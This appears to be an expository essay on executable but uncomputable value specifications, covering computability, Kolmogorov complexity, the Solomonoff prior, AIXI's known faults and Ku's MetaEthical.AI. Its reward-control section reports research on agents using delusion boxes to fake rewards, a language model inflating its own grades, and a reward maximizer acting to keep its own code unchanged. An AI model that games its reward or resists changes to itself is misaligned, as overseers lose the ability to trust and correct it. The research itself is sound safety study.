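# What an executable but uncomputable specification of values can establish

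## Formal goals, programs and the limits of computation

A formal specification of values is an exact statement, in mathematics or code, of what an artificial intelligence (AI) should aim at. Since 2012 a few researchers have written specifications that no physical computer could evaluate. Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) offered what was, to his knowledge, the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restriction, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. Later examples are June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, a program that defines values from a model of the brain, and QACI, a proposal from the research organization Orthogonal. All of them have a precursor in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's exact definition of an ideal agent, which no computer can run either.

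A specification is executable when its author writes it in a language with exact rules of evaluation, so that a machine with enough time and memory could run it. The interesting cases here are specifications that would be executable except for certain steps that no program can carry out, however long it runs. Understanding how such a step can still be well defined requires a little theory of computation.

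### Goals as functions, and why some authors define them indirectly

The usual way to formalize a goal is with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. A utility function for chess is easy to write. It assigns 1 to a win, ½ to a draw and 0 to a loss, and the rules of the game determine which final positions count as each.

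In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants a utility function proportional to the amount of human happiness in a world. No programming language has "happiness" among its primitives, the terms it takes as given, so the programmer has to define it. If the definition refers to human flourishing or human potential, those terms need definitions too. The definitions must eventually end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

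One could list moral principles and formalize each. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, complained that people who proposed such lists never asked, "what if I got the Four Great Moral Principles wrong?" He also complained that such lists leave things out. If human motivation has 245 components and a list captures ten of them, even perfectly, an AI that maximizes those ten will sacrifice the other 235 wherever that helps. It may, for instance, keep people from harm by taking away their liberty.

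His alternative was to have the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agree. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a good sense Fred wants box B. Bostrom calls the general strategy indirect normativity, and *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group summary of his book, describes it as specifying a way to specify what we value.

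Christiano wrote the idea as a single formula in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*: U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealized process of reflection. He thought that some utility function probably describes his preferences, but that it is unlikely to have a simple specification, and that if it has one, he does not know it. The hope is that a procedure may be easier to write out exactly than its result. For example, anyone can write a rule for finding the billionth prime number without knowing which number that is.

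It is not at all obvious that reflection is like prime-hunting in this respect. "An idealized process of reflection" is an English phrase, as hard to translate into operations on memory registers as "happiness" was. Yudkowsky granted that the procedure an AI starts with must be well defined in an engineering sense, even if the AI later rewrites itself.

### Four reasons why nobody can give the answer

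Someone could define U even though nobody can say what U assigns to any particular world. This could happen for four different reasons, which are easily confused.

A specification may be **undefined** because part of its definition is missing. Yudkowsky's own text has such a gap. The AI takes its knowledge of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. He calls this step a volition-extrapolating dynamic, but immediately warns that the name guarantees nothing, since one could give it to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. More computing power can't fill this gap, because there is nothing to run yet.

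**Intractable.** The definition may be complete, and a program may exist that always halts with the right answer, but only after more time than any physical machine has. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, mention chess as a problem that infinite computing power would make trivial: follow every line of play to its end and work backwards. Nobody will ever do this, though there is no mystery about what the perfect move means. (Programs play superb chess without it.)

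Some problems are **limit computable** but not computable. No program always halts with the right answer, but some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on it, without any signal that it has settled. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. A procedure can start with the guess "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if the program stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right for every program. But while it remains "no", an observer cannot tell whether the program will run forever or stop later. Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which one can interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer.

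No program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program stops. Suppose such a program H existed. Then we could write a program q that takes a program p as input and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. If H outputs yes, q loops forever, and if H outputs no, q stops. When q is given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

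Stephen Kleene gave this argument in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 book introduced the name "halting problem". Textbooks generally credit the argument to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the argument nor the word "halt" in Turing's paper. They still think qualified credit to Turing is fair, because his paper supplied the framework and proved closely related results.

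**Uncomputable even in the limit.** Turing asked whether a given digit-printing program prints infinitely many digits or eventually stops printing. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that prints one digit each time it finds a new pair of primes that differ by two. If there are infinitely many such pairs, it prints forever. If there are not, it eventually stops printing but keeps searching. Halting settles the halting problem for a program that halts, but no single event settles Turing's question, because any digit might be the last and printing might resume after any pause.

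The self-referential trick shows that no program can guess repeatedly whether other programs print finitely or infinitely many digits and always settle on the right answer. Suppose one could. Then we could build a program that tracks the guesses about itself, prints another digit whenever the current guess is "finitely many", and prints nothing while the guess is "infinitely many". If the guesses settle on "finitely many", it prints forever, and if they settle on "infinitely many", it stops printing, so the guesses are wrong in both cases. It is just as hard to determine whether a program stops on *every* possible input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains that this question would remain unsolvable even with a decision method for the halting problem.

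Strictly, "uncomputable" covers both limit computable problems and those beyond them. For a definition of values, the first question is whether the values are defined at all. If nobody can compute a utility function, that limits how it can be used, but if its author has left out part of it, she may not have given a definition.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity, an uncomputable quantity, appears often in this literature. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, writes it as C_U(x) = min{|y| : U(y) = x}, where |y| is the length of an input y on which the machine U outputs x. Since a computer stores everything as strings of bits, the measure also applies to a photograph or a physical theory.

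A Python program that contains the thousand-digit string 010101… in full, inside a print command, is 1,009 characters long. The program `print("01"*500)` prints the same string and is 15 characters long. The string's complexity, measured in characters of Python, is therefore at most 15. Running the shorter program confirms this, because a single example is enough to prove an upper bound.

To search for a program shorter than 15 characters, one could run all of the finitely many texts of 14 characters or fewer for one step, then for two steps, and so on, recording the length of the shortest one that has stopped with the right output. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, proves that for any string, the length recorded this way never rises and reaches the true value after some finite time, so Kolmogorov complexity is limit computable.

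Any program that is still running might stop tomorrow and print the thousand digits, and ruling this out in general would require solving the halting problem. With programs this short, a patient person could perhaps settle each remaining case by a separate argument, and Vitányi points out that the complexity of some particular strings can be determined. But no method works for all strings, and there is no running time after which the shortest program found so far is sure to be close to the minimum length for every string.

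Shen argues that even a cleverer method, one that doesn't run anything, could not certify arbitrarily high lower bounds on complexity. The argument is a formal version of an old paradox about the smallest number that one cannot define in twelve words. If some program could certify such bounds, another program could use it to search for a string certified as having complexity above a million bits, and print that string. The search program might be a few thousand bits long, plus twenty bits to write the number one million. It would therefore describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the certified bound.

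Proof is limited in the same way. For any formal theory that proves only true statements, there is a constant c such that the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "the complexity of this string exceeds n" when n is greater than c. Shen roughly estimates that c is no more than 100,000 for most natural choices. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000 bits, yet neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it. Such strings are typical, since a counting argument reviewed in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that at least 99.9 percent of all strings of a given length have no description more than ten bits shorter than themselves.

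In practice people estimate complexity with file compressors, which can badly overestimate it. A compressor can't shorten the binary digits of π, for example, although a short program prints them. Vitányi, who has used compressors this way, assumes that natural data contain no such hidden mathematical constructs.

### The choice of machine

The figure of 15 was a fact about Python. In another language the same string might cost 9 characters or 60. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Its idea is familiar from self-extracting archives, where a sender who is unsure whether the recipient has the right decompression program attaches it to the file. Let A and B be two machines, and let b be a program that makes A behave like B. Any program for B then works on A with b in front of it, so for every string x

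C_A(x) ≤ C_B(x) + |b|.

If both machines are "optimal", meaning that each can simulate any other by adding a fixed number of bits to the program, the two complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. Not every machine that can compute anything computable is optimal. Vitányi describes one that accepts a program only if the user enters it twice in a row. This doubles the complexity of every string, so no constant bounds the difference from an optimal machine.

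The constant does not depend on the string, but it can be large, and for short strings it can be larger than everything one wants to compare. Suppose A needs 300 bits to imitate B, and B needs 300 bits to imitate A. Two objects, x and y, might then have these complexities:

| | x | y | Simpler object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 40 bits | 90 bits | x |
| Machine B | 120 bits | 50 bits | y |

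Perhaps the designer of B built in an instruction that nearly spells out y. Between A and B, the complexity of x changes by 80 bits and that of y by 40. Both changes are well within the 300 bits that the theorem allows, but together they reverse the ranking. We can be sure that A and B agree on which of two objects is simpler only if the objects' complexities differ by more than 600 bits on one of the machines.

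The choice of machine or programming language usually matters little when measuring the complexity of a large object. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports that Andrei Kolmogorov thought the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* was as good as unique for "reasonable" machines. A definition of values that picks the simplest of several rival descriptions of a mind is safe if the descriptions differ by thousands of bits and changing the language shifts their complexity by at most a small constant. If they differ by only thirty bits, the choice of language may decide which values the definition attributes to the person.

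### The Solomonoff prior

Complexity ranks objects; Ray Solomonoff's prior gives them probabilities. Feed a universal machine with coin flips in place of a program. The probability that the flips happen to spell out a given program of 10 bits is 1 in 1,024, and for a program of 20 bits it is about one in a million. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

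M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output starts with x, leaving out any that merely extend a program already in the sum. Every program that could have produced the data counts, and short ones count for far more.

To predict the next digit after a run of 0101…, Solomonoff's method compares the prior probability of the run followed by 0 with that of the run followed by 1. According to Leike and Hutter, if the data come from any computable probability distribution, and a predictor that uses that distribution makes E errors, then Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a term of the order of √E. AIXI uses a closely related prior to choose its actions.

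M is uncomputable for the same reason that complexity is. Running more programs for longer approximates it from below, and its predictions are limit computable. M also depends on the choice of machine. In the example above, a string's prior probability on A could differ from that on B by a factor of up to 2^300, and overcoming that difference takes a lot of data. Some researchers have tried to estimate the complexity of very short strings from how often small machines print them. Vitányi objects that these complexities are below about 20 bits, while the constant in the theorem that links them to the prior is far larger than 100.

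With tools like these, an author can define a utility function exactly even though nobody could work out what it recommends. For example, the definition might start with the shortest program that reproduces a record of someone's brain and end with the verdict that program would output after a million years of simulated reflection. This raises the question of what an author shows by writing a definition that nobody can evaluate.

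## AIXI: an exact definition of an ideal agent and the faults it exposed

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an exact definition of how an agent should act when it does not know what kind of world it is in. Its goal is to collect reward, a number that arrives from outside. Whoever sends the reward decides what it stands for, so AIXI does not itself define human values. But researchers have worked on it for a quarter of a century, which makes it the best case for the view that a definition can be useful even if no machine will ever evaluate it.

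### The rule and one decision worked by hand

An agent and an environment take turns. In cycle k the agent takes an action, a_k, and the environment returns an observation, o_k, such as a camera image, and a reward, r_k. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. An observation and its reward together make up a percept. The agent's life ends after cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version of AIXI's rule in one line:

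a_k := arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1 r_1…o_m r_m.

The rule is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal machine, and q is a program that might be the environment. Given the agent's actions as input, U runs q and prints percepts. Each program has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, as in the Solomonoff prior. The sum over programs includes only those that print exactly the percepts in question, past and future, so AIXI learns by excluding programs that contradict what the agent has already seen. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Each Σ over percepts averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action given what the agent will have seen by then. Finally, "arg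 max" returns the action that achieves the maximum.

Suppose that an agent with two cycles left can pull lever A or lever B, and that only two programs are still consistent with its past. (In reality there are always infinitely many.)

| Program | Length | Weight | Lever A pays | Lever B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 bits | 4/4096 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1 | 4 |

Dividing the weights by their sum does not change which action is best, so we can give the first program a probability of 4/5 and the second 1/5. If the agent had only one cycle left, lever A would give a reward of 1 and lever B would give an average reward of 4/5 · 0 + 1/5 · 4 = 0.8, so AIXI would pull A.

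With two cycles left, pulling A gives a reward of 1 but no information, because both programs predict the same reward for A. The agent would then pull A again, for a total of 2. If it starts with B, there is a 4/5 chance that it gets nothing, learns that the first program is right, and switches to A, for a total of 1. There is a 1/5 chance that it gets 4 and pulls B again, for a total of 8. The average is 4/5 · 1 + 1/5 · 8 = 2.4, so AIXI pulls B, even though its definition includes no separate reward for exploration. Exploring is worthwhile here because the second max is inside the first Σ, so the agent chooses its second action after seeing the result of its first.

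AIXI does the same with every program and every possible future up to cycle m, so no computer can run it. But the rule is fully specified once its users choose the actions, the percepts, the lifetime and, in Hutter's words, "any reasonable" U. He argued that because AIXI is completely formal, people could use mathematics to state and answer questions about how a superintelligence would behave.

### Controlling the reward signal

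One such question is whether an agent that maximizes reward would seize control of the reward signal. Informal opinion was divided. According to Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users tried to train it to do. Hutter listed the question under the heading "drugs" and guessed "Likely no", reasoning that an agent that drugged itself would die and lose its long-term reward.

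Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) made the problem precise by putting a "delusion box" between the environment and an agent patterned on AIXI. The box is a function that can replace each observation before it reaches the agent. The agent writes the box's program as part of its action. At first the program passes every observation through unchanged.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P, since a working box can supply a reward of 1 for ever. Leaving it alone is worth less than P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if we generously assume that the agent would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The first quantity exceeds the second when

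P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects to earn 0.5 without the box will therefore use it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. For an agent that expects 0.9, the threshold is about 91 percent.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents. They argued that an agent with a goal defined by its observations would use the delusion box to make those observations show the goal achieved, and that an agent rewarded for correct predictions would use it to produce a predictable stream. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use the box, since it learns little from a program it wrote itself. They also considered worlds that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reward maximizer with a delusion box has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because once the reward is secure, only a change to the agent can threaten it.

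They called these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objected that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Africa and Ting (2025) give a full proof in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* ("Wireheading" is the usual name for this behaviour, after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.) They assume that one action, available in every state, always produces the maximum reward of 1, and that no action aimed at the task brings more than r_task, which is less than 1. An agent that always takes the first action gets the maximum reward at every step. An agent that works on the task even once loses at least 1 − r_task and can't make up the loss, because no later reward can exceed 1.

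The proof takes only a few lines because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. It does not apply to a chess program that cannot reach its own sensors. The remaining dispute is over whether a particular agent has a reliable way to tamper and whether it will discover it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, deliberately provides one: a tile in its grid world that lets the agent replace all its rewards with a number of about 10^16.

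Whether models learn to inflate their own grades is an empirical question, and Africa and Ting also trained two small language models that graded their own answers. When Llama-3.1-8B's reward for writing summaries was its own grade, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. Measured quality was about 0.20 for a model with an external judge. But summarizing models still overrated themselves by about 0.55 when their grades did not affect their reward, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the incentive can explain only the rest.

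Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent may not work out that its trainers care about the task and use reward only to point to it. It may equally conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and the paper argues that no observation can refute this.

The formal treatment also led to a repair. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put two kinds of agent side by side:

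reward agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

utility agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) u(s)

Here V(a) is the value of an action, B(s | a) is the agent's probability that the action leads to state s of the world, and B(r | s) is its probability of then receiving reward r. The reward does not appear in the second formula, so a utility agent gains nothing by tampering with it. But somebody still has to write the utility function u, which was the original problem.

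Everitt and Hutter treat reward as evidence about an unknown utility function u. They prove that, without further constraints, such an agent values each action exactly as the reward agent does, since it can tamper with the evidence until the evidence favours a utility function that is easy to satisfy. They therefore allow an action only if, in every state it might lead to, the probability the agent gives to each reward equals the probability it gives to the state's true utility having that value. A chess agent that plans to rig its sensor is certain of seeing a 1 but much less certain that the resulting state is really worth 1, so the constraint rules the action out. The constraint doesn't require a list of the possible forms of tampering in advance. Under it, the reward drops out of the agent's value formula, as it does for the utility agent.

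The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that the agent's beliefs about rewards and about utilities agree wherever the signal is accurate, and that at least one action passes the test. Everitt and Hutter left open how to construct such beliefs robustly. The designer now has to write a suitable prior over utility functions instead of a utility function, which isn't obviously easier.

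### An agent outside its world

In AIXI's rule, the programs q produce the percepts, while the actions come from outside the programs. No program in the sum can overwrite the agent's memory or predict what the agent will do. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game who never imagines that the game is simulating him. A real AI would be "embedded", meaning that it would be a physical part of the world it reasons about.

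The obvious way to embed AIXI is to apply the Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so that the agent looks for short programs that explain its own behaviour together with everything else. Researchers generally assumed this would fail and moved on to more elaborate constructions, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody had proved it. They call the simple version joint AIXI and test it in what is probably the easiest possible environment, where each percept copies the agent's last action, either 0 or 1.

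Joint AIXI can fail even here. For some infinite sequence of actions, its predictor infinitely often gives the correct next percept a probability below a fixed bound less than 1, so the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem, because the copying program is one of its candidate environments and keeps a fixed positive weight whatever the actions are.

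The missing probability goes to programs that stop printing, not to the wrong percept. Solomonoff's method includes these programs, and no algorithm can remove them all, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. The usual correction, called normalization, divides each probability by their total. Wyeth and Hutter show that with normalization, the joint predictor's probability for the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions are. Whether this also holds in environments that involve chance is an open problem.

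These results adapt a 2011 theorem about predicting selected bits of a sequence, and the failure depends on an adversary choosing a sequence of actions that no program could generate. In practice, joint AIXI's own policy would choose the actions, and it may never produce such a sequence. So it remains unknown whether joint AIXI behaves sensibly when it chooses its own actions, and the common assumption that it fails is so far only partly justified.

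In 2012, Orseau and Ring proposed a more radical approach, which treats the agent as only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

### Agents that must predict one another

AIXI considers only environments that a program can generate, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so when two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each faces an environment that is not among its hypotheses. A Bayesian agent's predictions are sure to converge on the truth if its prior gives the truth a positive probability, which game theorists call a grain of truth. Neither AIXI agent's prior contains one, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

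Simply enlarging the set of hypotheses does not help, because an agent that reasons about a larger set of environments is harder to compute and may fall outside the larger set too. There could also be a contradiction much like the one that makes the halting problem unsolvable. If two players can each predict the other exactly, one of them might predict what the other expects and do the opposite.

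In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a solution, which they called a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. For programs that always halt, it must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

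A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the oracle is allowed to toss a coin in that case.

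With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can belong to its own set of hypotheses. An agent can use the oracle to work out its best action, environments can use it too, and so an environment that contains other such agents is just one more program with access to the oracle. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, used this to construct a large class of policies that contains a grain of truth and is limit computable. He proved that certain agents using this class come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone, in any computable environment with several agents, even one they do not know in advance. (These agents do not follow AIXI's rule. They use Thompson sampling, which means picking one hypothesis at random in proportion to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true.)

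Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because it is easier to approximate than AIXI. Its serious limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what we can learn from it about an agent that improves its own program.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with joint prediction. Its agents hold beliefs about entire universes, each containing the agent itself, and predict their own actions as well as their percepts. The paper proves that these agents have a grain of truth and can therefore predict one another consistently, without an endless regress of predictions about predictions.

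The repair also changes how the agents decide. Two similar agents have a shorter joint description than two unrelated ones, so a prior that favours short programs favours universes in which other agents resemble the agent itself. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Suppose two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Classical game theory recommends defection. An agent of the new kind reasons that its copy will do whatever it does, and cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning, called evidential decision theory, is rational. The theorems cannot settle that dispute, because they describe only what such agents do.

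Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximate equilibria in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. These beliefs depend on the agent's prior as well as its experience, and other work on AIXI shows how much harm a prior can do.

### How much the prior decides

In the two-lever example, AIXI tried lever B because the second program was only two bits longer than the first. Suppose the second program is five bits longer on a different universal machine. The odds are then 32 to 1, trying B first is worth only 40/33, or about 1.2, and AIXI pulls A twice. Since A gives the same reward in both programs, the agent never learns whether B would have been better. If it had at least 11 cycles left, it would try B, because one wasted pull would matter less.

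The choice of machine changes complexities only by a constant, and a Solomonoff predictor recovers from a poor prior because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. For a while, this gave reason to hope that the choice was harmless in general. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this difference to prove that the choice can do harm, by constructing priors under which the agent expects to lose all future reward if it experiments.

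Choose any computable policy, such as "do nothing". Let ξ be AIXI's usual mixture of all environments, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent departs from the policy even once, ν gives it a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Now combine them into a new prior,

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small number. This is still a legitimate prior of the kind that AIXI uses, and it gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

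Suppose ε is 0.01, so ν starts with 100 times the weight of ξ. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no experience can change the ratio of their weights. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, departing from the policy is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, even if ξ would then give the maximum reward for ever. Following the policy is therefore better whenever its expected reward is more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With such a prior, AIXI will follow even a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, although guessing at random would be right half the time.

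The machine behind such a prior need not be very unusual. By Leike and Hutter's bound, it can simulate the ordinary machine with about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to simulate it depends mainly on how complicated the policy is, and "do nothing" is a simple policy. Requiring that each machine can simulate the other with few extra bits would therefore not help much. Leike and Hutter also observe that this requirement leaves open which machine to compare with.

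Two claims about AIXI's optimality turned out to be much weaker than they seemed. The first was that AIXI scores highest on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. This is true if the measure and the agent use the same prior. If the priors differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

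The second claim was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. Given a policy and a supposedly better rival, they construct an environment that leads both to a point where they act differently, and from then on gives the first policy a reward of 1 and the rival 0.

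The known repairs make the agent explore more than AIXI would. The average performance over time of a variant called BayesExp approaches that of the best policy for its environment, whichever universal machine its designer chose. But BayesExp explores by taking actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this performance standard by falling into an inescapable trap and then doing as well as possible inside it. Leike later proved a similar guarantee for Thompson sampling and showed that the agent's losses stay small relative to its lifetime if it can always recover from its mistakes. No one has found a version of AIXI that is both independent of its prior and careful in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

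### Goals when the picture of the world changes

Everitt and Hutter's utility agent has a goal defined over states of the world. This works as long as the agent keeps the description of the world in which the goal was written. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's inventory of what exists.

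De Blanc tried to resolve a very small ontological crisis. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand in the last cell on the right. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searches for a map from the new cells to the old ones, and another in the opposite direction, that make the two models' predictions of the agent's movements and sensations match as closely as possible.

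The best result of ten runs matched the old right end with the new right end. This preserved the agent's goal, because the agent could observe when it had reached the end of the corridor. The new middle cell corresponded to each of the two old middle cells with probability about one half. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would have given full utility to the new second cell and about half as much to the middle cell, a compromise that goal did not include.

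De Blanc called his own method ad hoc and too slow for large models. He noted that AIXI avoids the problem by valuing its percepts, which stay the same whatever theory the agent adopts. He found this solution unsatisfactory because reward is only a proxy for the changes we want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalizes AIXI by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function over complete histories of actions and percepts. A designer must still define what she wants in terms of those actions and percepts. If her function depended only on observations, the agent could satisfy it with a delusion box. She could penalize use of the box by making the function depend on actions too, but she would have to know which actions count as using it.

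Wyeth and Hutter also found that a well-defined utility function can leave an agent with no best course of action. Suppose an agent may press a button once, at any time t, for a utility of 1 − 1/t, with no penalty for delay. Waiting one more step is always better, so there is no best time to press, though never pressing is worst of all. They rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which here means roughly that the far future can change the utility only slightly.

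Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict nothing after a certain point, so a utility function over histories must assign a value to histories that stop. One interpretation is that the agent has died. Another is that the agent knows nothing about what comes next, in which case it might prepare for the worst continuation that its set of possible rewards allows.

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, whether the end of the interaction is interpreted as death or as ignorance of what follows. If the end means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2 · (¼ + 1/16 + …) = ⅔, so the safe action is better. If it means ignorance, the worst possible continuation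 is a reward of 1 at every step, because the environment offers no smaller reward. That adds ⅔, for a total of 4/3, so the risky action is better.

The two interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, because then the worst continuation is worth the same as death. The ambiguity had little effect on AIXI as long as people used such rewards. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the lost probability usually corresponds to a real chance of death, but they say that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

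### Claims that a proof can overturn

Several beliefs about AIXI turned out to be false or true but uninformative, although the definition itself cannot be false. People had believed that AIXI would probably leave its reward signal alone, that any reasonable choice of machine would do, and that Pareto optimality distinguished it from other agents. Because the rule was exact, researchers could prove things about it without first settling what Hutter had meant. Hutter himself co-authored most of the papers that exposed the faults. None of these papers required running AIXI, because the researchers could construct environments and calculate what the rule implies in them.

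In his corridor example, by contrast, de Blanc judged his map by whether its answer agreed with intuition, because nobody had defined what a correct translation of a goal would be. Without such a standard, no proof can show that a method is wrong, even if it looks odd.

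## MetaEthical.AI: a program that defines values from a model of the brain

In 2019 June Ku released MetaEthical.AI, a program that takes models of the world and of human brains as input and outputs a goal for an AI. Ku introduced it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, calling it "AIXI for Friendliness". Yudkowsky calls an AI friendly if it reliably benefits people. AIXI receives its goal from outside as reward, whereas Ku's program has to derive the goal from the models of people's brains.

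Defining values from a model of the brain requires answers to two old philosophical questions: what, if anything, makes a moral claim true (metaethics), and what makes a thought or a word mean what it does (metasemantics). De Blanc had only intuition to judge a translation by, but Ku's program contains exact rules for translating a brain's states into beliefs and wishes and for working out what those beliefs and wishes are about.

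A few weeks later Ku posted the top levels of a more readable outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The program finds the beliefs and values in each brain and works out what each person would value after reasoning better by their own standards. It then restates the results in terms of things in the world and combines them using a social welfare function, which is a rule for turning many people's preferences into one set.

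### The inputs

The main function, `metaethical_ai_u`, takes a model of the world, `w`, and a set of models of brains, `bs`. All of these are what Ku calls causal Markov models, from which one can generate a causal model of the kind developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's models consist of variables and rules for how each one depends on its direct causes, so they can be used to predict the effects of outside interference. A room and its thermometer get warmer together, but if somebody holds a match to the thermometer, a causal model predicts that the room's temperature will stay the same. "Markov" means that the present state, together with whatever acts on it, determines what happens next or how probable it is, regardless of earlier states.

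Ku assumes that the models are complete down to a low level and that computing power is unlimited. Ku imagined an oracle that has a causal model of the actual world and the brains in it, and thought that whole-brain emulations would probably also work. The program also takes its list of what exists in the world from `w`. Whoever fills the set `bs` decides whose values count. Ku's descriptions mention adult human brains, so with that choice children and animals would count only as far as adults care about them.

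### Finding a decision algorithm in a brain

A low-level model of a brain contains states and transitions between them, but no entry for "believes that it is raining". The function `implemented_by` therefore matches each brain with a decision algorithm, a description of the same system in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices.

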